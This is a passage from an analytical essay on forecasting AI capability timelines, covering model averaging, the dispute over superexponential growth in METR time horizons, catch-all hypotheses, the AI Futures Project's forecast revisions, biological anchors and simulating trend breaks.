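Averaging also fails if every listed model is false. The weights still sum to 1, so they measure only how the models compare with one another. Suppose each new observation is on average 1.22 times as probable under one false curve as under another. After 50 observations the ratio is about 20,000 to 1, and the first curve has almost all the weight. Stacking can avoid this by choosing the mixture of models that best predicts held-back data, but the mixture still contains only the listed models.

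A weighted average of forecasts can't be higher than the highest of them. The central forecasts from the single sigmoid, the two-part curve and METR's older exponential were all far below the time horizon that METR measured in February 2026, so averaging them would also have given too low a forecast, whatever the weights.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

The choice of weights has been most controversial for superexponential growth. In its April 2025 model, the AI Futures Project gave 45% each to superexponential and exponential growth, and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling required 10% less growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) than the one before. If the first doubling requires growth c, and each later doubling requires d times as much as the one before, then infinitely many doublings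 require c/(1 − d), by the same sum as in the earlier seven-month example. This is 10c for d = 0.9, 12.5c for d = 0.92, the median in the project's next model, and infinite for d = 1. Small changes in d therefore have large effects. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 in the newer model delays superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

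In June 2025, titotal objected that the project had neither the data nor the conceptual arguments to justify putting so much weight on this curve. titotal drew two three-parameter curves that fitted METR's measurements almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal also noticed that c/(1 − d) does not contain the current time horizon, so with c and d unchanged, AI would reach an infinite horizon on the same date whether it started from 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

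The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past, and that its original reasoning had been underdeveloped. It replied to the 15-nanosecond example that a lower starting horizon should come with a slower first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on the ability already reached. It kept the superexponential curve, and by December 2025 thought that the weight should have been higher than 45%, on two conceptual grounds:

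- Exponential growth cannot reach an infinite time horizon in finite time. If an AI system better than people at every task is possible with finite effective compute, growth must therefore eventually be superexponential.
- Long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills transfer well from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

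Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's time-horizon measurements. He considers superexponential growth fairly likely once AI speeds up AI research, but he objects to inferring it from recent data. Developers had just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning models from a small base, which gives rapid gains until it costs about as much as the rest of training. A later technique could produce another such rise, but the shape of this one doesn't show how often they occur. He also argues that an AI system with twice the horizon needs about twice the training compute, because it gets feedback half as often, so exponential growth in compute should produce exponential growth in horizons. He would forecast one year ahead from the last year of data and five years ahead from the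 last five.

A member of the project replied that he mostly agreed with Hilton about the data. So the disagreement is about priors, and new measurements will resolve it only slowly. It is also narrower than it looks from the two percentages, because Hilton's 5% applies to a curve extrapolated from the data, while the project's 45% applies to a shape its members expect for other reasons.

Neither conceptual argument is conclusive. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that the argument from infinite horizons partly assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, that might equally mean the current path does not lead there. Hilton adds that no real system is perfectly reliable. An AI system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks should manage ten in a row only about 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, its 50% horizon would be finite,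 at about 69 million years. The project responds that a much faster system could make many attempts in the time a person needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, though the system would have to be able to recognize it.

On transferable skills, *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* notes that people who do well in a week-long work trial usually do well in the job, whereas AI can already pass many work trials for jobs it cannot do. The paper still treats superexponential growth as plausible, especially for AI research. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) also accepts that growth should eventually become superexponential, but notes that there is little data on how strong the effect would be.

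Evidence from 2026 is mixed. An analyst at Redwood Research writes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that 50% time horizons are already well into superexponential growth. Hilton now asks whether progress in mathematics has sped up in the same way. He quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had seen the length of problems AI could solve grow tenfold a year, from five seconds for grade-school questions to 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown extrapolated that trend and expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in perhaps 2028, but AI solved one in 2026. Hilton writes that a careful study confirming the acceleration would be substantial evidence against his argument, though he notes that Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks did not speed up over the same period.

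METR's measurements do not show doublings getting steadily faster. In January 2026, when the best horizon was a little over five hours, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Reaching 27 hours took another 2.3 doublings. With effective compute growing steadily and d at 0.92, the doubling time should have fallen to about 73 days by then, but METR's November estimate was about 110 days. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed and the estimates are noisy, but it fits a single change to a faster exponential at least as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

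The four curves from the reanalysis show how much the weights matter. The table estimates the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030, treating each curve's range of dates as roughly normal. The exponential and the curve with a ceiling share the rest of the weight.

| Curve | Chance by end of 2030 | Weights with 5% on faster growth | Weights with 45% on faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | under 1% | 85% | 45% |
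| Quadratic | 85% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Power law | 70% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| With a ceiling | about 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | | **4%** | **35%** |

We can't yet tell from data which column is closer to the truth, so a forecast of 4% or 35% mostly reflects the forecaster's prior. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and adds methods based on other measurements.

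### The catch-all hypothesis

Even a long list of curves may not include the right one. The philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists should reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories they have proposed is true. If a forecaster considers an exponential, a superexponential and a logistic curve, the catch-all covers everything else, including methods nobody has thought of. Once each known alternative has its own branch, "model unsound" in the formula refers only to the catch-all.

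The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so nobody can calculate how probable the data were under it. Suppose the exponential starts at 50%, the superexponential at 30% and the catch-all at 20%, and that a new measurement had a probability of 0.1 under the exponential and 0.3 under the superexponential. The superexponential is now ahead of the exponential by 9 to 5, whatever the catch-all predicts. But the catch-all's new probability depends on how probable the measurement was under it. If that was 0.02, the catch-all falls to 3%, and if it was 0.5, the catch-all rises to 42%. A forecaster can therefore compare the named curves fairly well without knowing how much to trust them as a group.

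The history of science is one reason not to make the catch-all small. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their time and that later scientists accepted. His main cases come from 19th-century work on heredity, in which scientists ruled out the rival theories they knew about but did not imagine the one that won. Choosing the best known option is unreliable when the right one is often missing. However, the rate at which theories turn out false is probably too high to use as q, because a false theory can still predict well. Newton's mechanics was replaced but still predicts the paths of spacecraft. A forecaster only needs to know how often curves fail to predict well enough.

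### Revising forecasts when a new possibility appears

When someone thinks of a new possibility, the forecaster has to assign it a probability. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this step, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose that before reasoning models appeared, a forecaster gave 60% to an exponential, 20% to a logistic curve and 20% to the catch-all. On hearing of a training method that might steepen the trend, the forecaster could move 15 points from the catch-all to this new hypothesis, which would leave the exponential three times as probable as the logistic curve.

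The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson showed that this rule can fail, because a new possibility may change what the old evidence means. The forecaster might have preferred the exponential because growth had not slowed. If a new training method could have kept growth going while older methods reached their limits, the lack of a slowdown is weaker evidence against a logistic curve for those older methods, and the three-to-one ratio should fall. Ge and colleagues interpreted the arrival of reasoning models in much the same way.

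Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, also philosophers, suggested in 2016 that Bayesians could either leave the catch-all's probability as an unknown or treat every result as conditional on the current list of theories. Both options avoid claiming more than the calculation supports, but neither gives a forecaster the single number that a forecasting question requires.

If the forecaster takes probability from the catch-all after each discovery, its share keeps shrinking. In the example it falls from 20% to 5%, and after a few more discoveries it would almost disappear. But when someone discovers an important method that the forecaster had not imagined, that is evidence that the list was incomplete, and it may justify a larger catch-all for the next forecast. How much to raise it depends on how surprising the discovery was and how often such surprises have come.

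### Choosing numbers for the unsound branch

A forecaster still needs a value for u, the chance of the event if no listed model is right. One option is to take u from a wider version of the model's own forecast. In the May 2027 example, keeping the same center but doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of a one-month horizon from 9% to 25%. With q at 20%, the adjusted forecast is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 12%. The same method would leave a 50% forecast unchanged and lower a 91% forecast to about 88%. This method assumes that a wrong model is as likely to underestimate the speed of progress as to overestimate it.

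Leaving out the correction still involves choosing numbers, though critics can fairly object that the forecaster invented both the 25% and the 20%. Reporting the model's output unchanged assumes either that the model is certainly sound or that the event is exactly as likely if the model is wrong. Multiplying the output by P(sound) and stopping there assumes that the event cannot happen if the model is wrong. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about decisions. Someone who ignores advanced AI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids every long commitment is assuming that it may be near. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, likewise holds that people who cannot avoid a choice must work with rough and contested probabilities.

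This answers the claim that forecasters could do without the number, but it doesn't show that any particular number is right. Anyone who doubts the inputs can vary them. For a model output of 5%, varying q from 10% to 30% and u from 10% to 50% gives adjusted forecasts from 5.5% to 18.5%. If the forecaster trusts only the 20% for q, the adjusted forecast must still be between 4% and 24%. Such a range is more informative than 10% alone, although the forecaster has to pick a point within it if the question is scored on one probability.

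A forecaster who dislikes the model's output can adjust q and u until the answer looks right, and the formula then adds only an appearance of rigor. Writing both numbers down before running the model prevents this. The forecaster should also check what the model's interval already includes. If its spread comes from past forecast errors, it reflects some earlier trend breaks, and the unsound branch should cover only the failures that remain.

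## Whether omitted factors should move a forecast earlier or later

A trend model can leave out obstacles as easily as breakthroughs. A shortage of chips, electricity, training data or money would slow the trend, and so would a law that limited training. The May 2027 example used a wider distribution on the assumption that obstacles and breakthroughs balance. They may not, so a forecaster has to decide whether to move the distribution as well as how much to widen it.

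Suppose a trend model gives a normal distribution for the date of some milestone, centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years.

| Distribution | Arrival by 2028 | By 2030 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center 2030, standard deviation 2 years | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| Center 2030, standard deviation 3 years | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| Center 2031, standard deviation 3 years | 16% | 37% | 84% |

Widening raises the chance of an early arrival from 16% to 25%. Moving the center a year later brings it back to 16%, so on a question about 2028 the two corrections cancel exactly. They don't cancel on the other dates. In general, if the standard deviation grows from s to s′, the chance of arrival by date T stays the same when the center μ moves later by

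(μ − T) × (s′/s − 1)

For 2028 that is 2 × 0.5 = 1 year, and for 2026 it would be 2 years. A forecaster who doubts a model should therefore raise the probability of an early arrival, unless they have separate evidence that the omitted factors mostly cause delay.

A long late tail raises the average wait but is not a reason to move the median forecast later. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the trend's speed, and the true speed is as likely to be double as half. The wait is then either two years or eight, which averages five. In a smooth distribution where speeding up and slowing down by any given factor are equally likely, the median stays at four.

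The most likely course of events is also a poor guide to the median. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland discusses *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. He explains that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a scenario that always picks the most likely event will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. Lifland recalls that 2027 was the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and the team regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years. When a distribution has a long late tail, its most likely year usually comes before its median.

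### Two adjustments to the same model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, and two of the project's forecasters published their own views alongside the model's output. The main milestone was Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, slows it as computing power and hiring grow more slowly, and speeds it up as AI takes over research work. It already accounts for some obstacles and some sources of acceleration, so an adjustment for omitted factors should cover only the rest.

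Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid 2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had two main reasons:

- He expected unknown limitations and mistakes in the model to make its dates too early. He had made the same move with the previous model, whose median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, by choosing 2030 instead. A year later 2030 looked closer to the truth to him. He made a smaller allowance this time because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly.
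- The model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought data could turn out to be either more or less of a constraint, but guessed that modeling it would delay the date somewhat, especially if developers could not rely fully on synthetic data.

The data argument is based on a specific obstacle and an account of how it would work, while the argument from unknown mistakes is based on experience with past errors. When the project replaced its old model, the date for a superhuman coder at median parameter values moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Four changes each made the date later: new parameter estimates added about one year, a smaller effect from AI automation about two, slower growth in computing power and staff about one, and the need for computing power to run experiments about one. But the errors people find are not a random sample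 of the errors that exist. The old model's early dates attracted critics who looked for reasons to expect delay, and mistakes that made the forecast too late probably received less attention.

Kokotajlo moved his whole forecast one year later, which shifted his median for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030. He widened both tails, giving a 9% chance of extreme developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. He thought caution meant leaning toward later dates, and he was uneasy about relying so heavily on METR's trend. Like Hilton, he expected the recent gains from scaling reinforcement learning to slow once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute.

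Kokotajlo added that he had private information pointing towards shorter timelines, and that he expected his next revision to move his forecast earlier. In principle, a forecaster who expects to revise in a known direction should revise by the average expected amount immediately. If he thought that in three months his median would be either unchanged or a year earlier, his current distribution should already have reflected both possibilities.

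Both forecasters adjusted in the opposite direction for the speed of progress after Automated Coder. Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that point from the model's 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would speed up progress. He still thought unknown mistakes were a reason to expect slower progress, but judged the named omissions more important. The same forecaster using the same model can therefore adjust in different directions for different questions.

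### The revisions of April and August 2026

The project's medians for Automated Coder moved earlier in both of its next updates.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, model output | 2029 | late 2030 |
| December 2025, adjusted | 2030 | mid 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mostly to faster progress in coding than they had expected. METR's revised tasks and newly tested AI models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one. This second change concerned how far the trend has to go,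 which a fitted curve cannot determine.

Other evidence supported a later forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in May 2028. A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement makes the choice of metric less of a concern. It does less to address obstacles that would affect all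 three methods, such as a chip shortage, which could slow time horizons, uplift and revenue together.

The three forecasters still disagreed most about late dates. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, Brendan Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070, although their 10th percentiles all fell in the first half of 2027.

These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude regulation and voluntary pauses. A forecast of the actual date has to include them. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and there is a 15% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out for that year, the unconditional chance is 0.85 × 60% = 51%.

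### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study between August and October, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

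METR's estimate of about twice the historical rate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including AI models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

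METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

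Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up.

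Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so labor must become 4 to 9 times as productive to make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required productivity increase to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Both figures are rough, but if they are about right and the gains compound, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

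Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above the company's previous trend for a different reason. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's account that its researchers made the underlying advances without significant help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public AI models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading untenable. A jump from a new method would move a forecast earlier by a fixed amount, whereas self-reinforcing acceleration would move it earlier by a growing amount.

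### The November revision and unresolved milestones

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI system that could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone comes after Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median for Superhuman AI Researcher had been 2031 in December 2025 and about the end of 2028 in August.

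They inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The model included AI automation, so the error came from estimating a factor badly rather than omitting one. The project's first attempt to explain the error was inconclusive.

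One of their new forecasts keeps the old model but retains only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 makes the date later, because it implies slower growth in the speed-up. Selecting futures this way is the correct way to update a sound model, but an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence against the model. If a forecaster thought the model had a 20% chance of being unsound, and gave such an acceleration a 30% chance if it were unsound, that 20% should rise to about 65%. Simpler extrapolations in the same update, which depend less on the model, give dates from July 2027 to mid 2028.

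Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the changes correct an earlier failure to take the companies' own accounts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasts from the previous 18 months were too slow. This is a reason to be wary of automatically moving forecasts later, though forecasters who have just moved theirs years earlier may already have made the correction.

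None of these milestones has arrived, so nobody can yet check whether the December adjustments improved the forecasts. The later medians are only what the same people now believe, and they may be wrong again. Lifland's favorable view of his earlier adjustment had the same weakness, since he compared 2030 with his beliefs in December 2025 rather than with an outcome. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the old model's forecast of December 2028 for a superhuman coder will have been too late, and his move to 2030 will have increased the error. If coding is still not fully automated in 2031, his move to 2030 and his later one will both look justified.

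The passage of time provides a little evidence before then. Suppose 2026 ends without the extreme developments that Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance. His forecast gave that outcome a 91% probability, and a forecaster who gave the developments 3% would have given it 97%. The ratio is 0.94, which is too close to 1 to favor either forecast much. Measurements of intermediate steps provide more evidence. Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows that growth in time horizons had not slowed after eleven months. This counts against one of his reasons for moving later, but it doesn't settle the date of the milestone.

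### Biological anchors

The error in Cotra's best-known earlier forecast also came from a factor she had included. Her 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of the time. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. The anchors were biological quantities, such as the computation performed by a human brain over a lifetime or by evolution in total. Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

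The main evidence available on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on the broader problem and assumed a halving every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, algorithms become 16 times more efficient if the halving time is 2.5 years, 181 times if it is 16 months, and about 33,000 times if it is eight months.

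Suppose that transformative AI needs ten billion times the computing power of a large training run in 2020, and that hardware and budgets together provide 1.8 times more each year. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every 2.5 years, developers reach the requirement in 2047. If the halving takes 16 months, they reach it in 2041, and if it takes eight months, in 2034. Cotra's cautious adjustment moved the forecast in the wrong direction, but by this calculation even the unadjusted figure would have made it much too late.

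Not all of the difference came from breakthroughs after 2020. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the Transformer, invented in 2017, became more valuable as computing budgets grew. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and attributed the change more to further thought and discussion than to events. A later model by Tom Davidson, which used the same kind of anchor, originally gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

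Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in December 2021. He argued that AI would use computing power so differently from brains or evolution that the amounts they used are almost no guide to how much AI needs. In his view, new methods change the requirement by large and unpredictable factors, so an estimate based on the methods of 2020 would become irrelevant before anyone had the computing power it called for. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own behavior implied a median well before 2050, but he declined to derive a date from the argument. If methods are that unpredictable, the argument supports a much wider distribution, but moving the center of that distribution requires a further claim about how soon new methods will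 arrive.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism missed a more modest reading of the report, as a bound on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. If known methods would succeed by some date given enough computing power, better methods could only make success come sooner. Unforeseen breakthroughs would then make the report's dates too late, which would not weaken a claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by a certain time.

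### When a forecast without breakthroughs gives a latest date

Karnofsky's reading is valid under certain conditions. Let K be the date on which known methods would succeed, and N the date on which some new method would. AI arrives on the earlier of the two, so for any date t

P(arrival by t) ≥ P(K ≤ t)

The probability on the right must account for everything that could delay known methods. They might be unable to do the job, the estimated requirement might be too low, or computing power, data and money might grow more slowly than the forecast assumes. If a model gives a 90% chance by 2060 assuming no obstacles, and there is a 25% chance of an obstacle that lasts beyond 2060, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.75 × 90%, or about 68%. A new method might get around some obstacles, such as a shortage of data, but not a ban.

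Yudkowsky disputed the first condition. He suspected that models with the same basic design as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, even with vastly more training. Later models with that design far surpassed GPT-3, although developers also changed how they trained them. Moravec's forecast is a better example of a bound that failed. By 2010 the largest supercomputers performed well over a hundred times as many operations per second as he thought a brain required, but nobody knew how to turn that power into human-level AI. A reader who had treated 2010 as the latest plausible date would have been wrong because the calculation left out this obstacle.

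To serve as a bound, the forecast must also not assume any of the breakthroughs it is meant to leave out. Cotra's report assumed that algorithms would keep improving, which requires at least some new ideas. If algorithms did not improve at all, the example above would give 2059 instead of 2047, and only the later date could be a bound.

A fitted trend is even less suitable as a latest arrival date, because its slope includes past breakthroughs. If breakthroughs stopped in the random-arrival example, a milestone 12 doublings away would take six years instead of four, even if no other obstacle appeared.

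## Adding possible breakthroughs to a trend model

A forecaster can build trend breaks into the model itself instead of adjusting its output afterwards. Kokotajlo has suggested giving each year some chance that a new paradigm changes the slope. The economists Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann published a formal version of this idea in 2006. In their model, each stretch between breaks has its own parameters, drawn from a shared distribution that the forecaster estimates from past data. The forecast then allows for future breaks similar in size and spacing to past ones. When the economists tested the model on US Treasury bill rates, it predicted later data better than a range of other methods.

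### How the simulation works

The forecaster chooses a yearly chance of a break, a distribution for its size, and whether it changes the level or the slope of the trend. A computer then repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw the growth that the trend would produce without a break, using the trend model's own distribution.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each year. If it is below the yearly chance, a break happens in that year.
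3. Draw a date, a direction and a size for each break.
4. Add up the growth and record whether the metric has passed the target.

The forecast is the share of runs that pass the target. With 10,000 runs, a result of 24% has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the inputs.

As in the random-arrival model, if breaks arrive at an average rate of p a year and each adds J doublings to the level, they add an average of p × J × T doublings over T years. If each break instead adds δ doublings a year to the slope, the average is p × δ × T²/2, because earlier breaks add doublings for more years. With p = 0.25 and both J and δ at 1.5, level breaks add an average of 0.4 doublings in the first year and slope breaks add 0.2. The two totals are equal after two years. After five years, level breaks have added an average of 1.9 doublings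 and slope breaks 4.7.

If a trend's slope changes and later changes back, the trend stays shifted from its original path. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that if the recent speed-up from reinforcement learning ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The shift grows for as long as the faster pace lasts. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months for two years, instead of every seven months, it would end up 3.2 doublings ahead, which is nearly two years of progress at the old pace.

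### A worked example

Suppose a trend model predicts 3 doublings over the next year, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Four doublings would be 1.33 standard deviations above the prediction, so the chance of at least 4 is 9%.

The forecaster now adds a 25% chance of an upward break worth 1.5 doublings and a 15% chance of a downward break of the same size, with at most one break in the year. At 3 doublings a year, a break halfway through the year adds 1.5 doublings if it doubles the slope and removes 1.5 if it stops growth.

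| Case | Chance | Average doublings | Chance of at least 4 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 60% | 3 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Upward break | 25% | 4.5 | 74.8% | 18.7% |
| Downward break | 15% | 1.5 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| **Total** | | **3.15** | | **24.2%** |

The estimate rises from 9% to 24%, and more than three-quarters of that 24% comes from the upward break. Drawing the date of the slope change at random instead of fixing it at midyear gives 22%.

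Adding the breaks also raises average growth from 3 doublings to 3.15. If the fitted slope already includes the average effect of past breaks, adding them counts some of them twice. Lowering the base slope to 2.85 brings the average back to 3 and changes the answer to 21%. If the fitted window contained no breaks, 24% is the better figure.

The standard deviation needs the same check. With the base slope lowered, the whole distribution has a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, up from 0.75. If a forecaster got the 0.75 from the errors of earlier forecasts, it already includes some breaks, so the forecaster should add fewer.

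### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The third column leaves the base slope at 3, and the last column adjusts it to keep average growth at 3.

| Input | New value | Base slope 3 | Average kept at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 24% | 21% |
| Chance of an upward break | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Size of an upward break | 0.5 doublings | 12% | 14% |
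| | 3 doublings | 30% | 26% |
| Chance of a downward break | 5% | 25% | 18% |
| | 30% | 23% | 24% |
| Standard deviation without a break | 0.5 doublings | 22% | 20% |
| | 1 doubling | 27% | 23% |

The chance and size of an upward break matter most. When average growth is held fixed, size matters more than chance, because a more frequent upward break also lowers the base slope. A higher chance of a downward break raises the base slope, which makes fast growth slightly more likely in the last column. If a fitted slope of 3 includes some slowdowns, growth in a year without one must be faster than 3.

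The size of a break matters even more for extreme targets. With the base slope at 3, the trend alone gives about a 1-in-30,000 chance of at least 6 doublings. Adding the original breaks raises that chance to 0.6%, and enlarging the upward break to 3 doublings raises it to 12.5%. If the size of the upward break is uncertain, with an average of 1.5 doublings and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of at least 6 doublings is 2.9%, while the chance of at least 4 is 22%, close to the original answer. A forecaster asked about an extreme outcome therefore needs a full distribution of break sizes.

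Simulating breaks is not always necessary. A normal distribution with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 gives a 20% chance of at least 4 doublings, almost the same as the 21% from the simulation. But when breaks are rare and large, a normal distribution can overstate the chance of reaching a moderate target and miss most of the chance of reaching an extreme one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a break worth 4 doublings, and the forecaster lowers the base slope to keep the average at 3. The standard deviation is then 1.15. A normal distribution with that average and standard deviation gives a 19% chance of at least 4 doublings and a 0.5% chance of at least 6, while the simulation gives 10% and 4.3%.

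### Breaks in capability metrics since 2024

The best-documented recent break in trend came with reasoning models. They brought an immediate jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of the four metrics in Epoch AI's April 2026 study. The study used eight curves: a straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one possible bend, and five smoothly accelerating curves. The fastest of these five was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

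Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding windows of data. It fitted every curve to the data in the window, measured its errors on later AI models, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process. For time horizons, the first window ended in January 2024. Epoch AI decided in advance to use errors over the following six months as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting AI models or only the main numbered releases, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

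This design addresses a commenter's objection in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* that a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI chose between a straight and a bent line within each window using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for every parameter. With 15 data points, the criterion favors the bent line only if its two extra parameters, the bend's date and its change in slope, together cut the squared error by at least about 30%.

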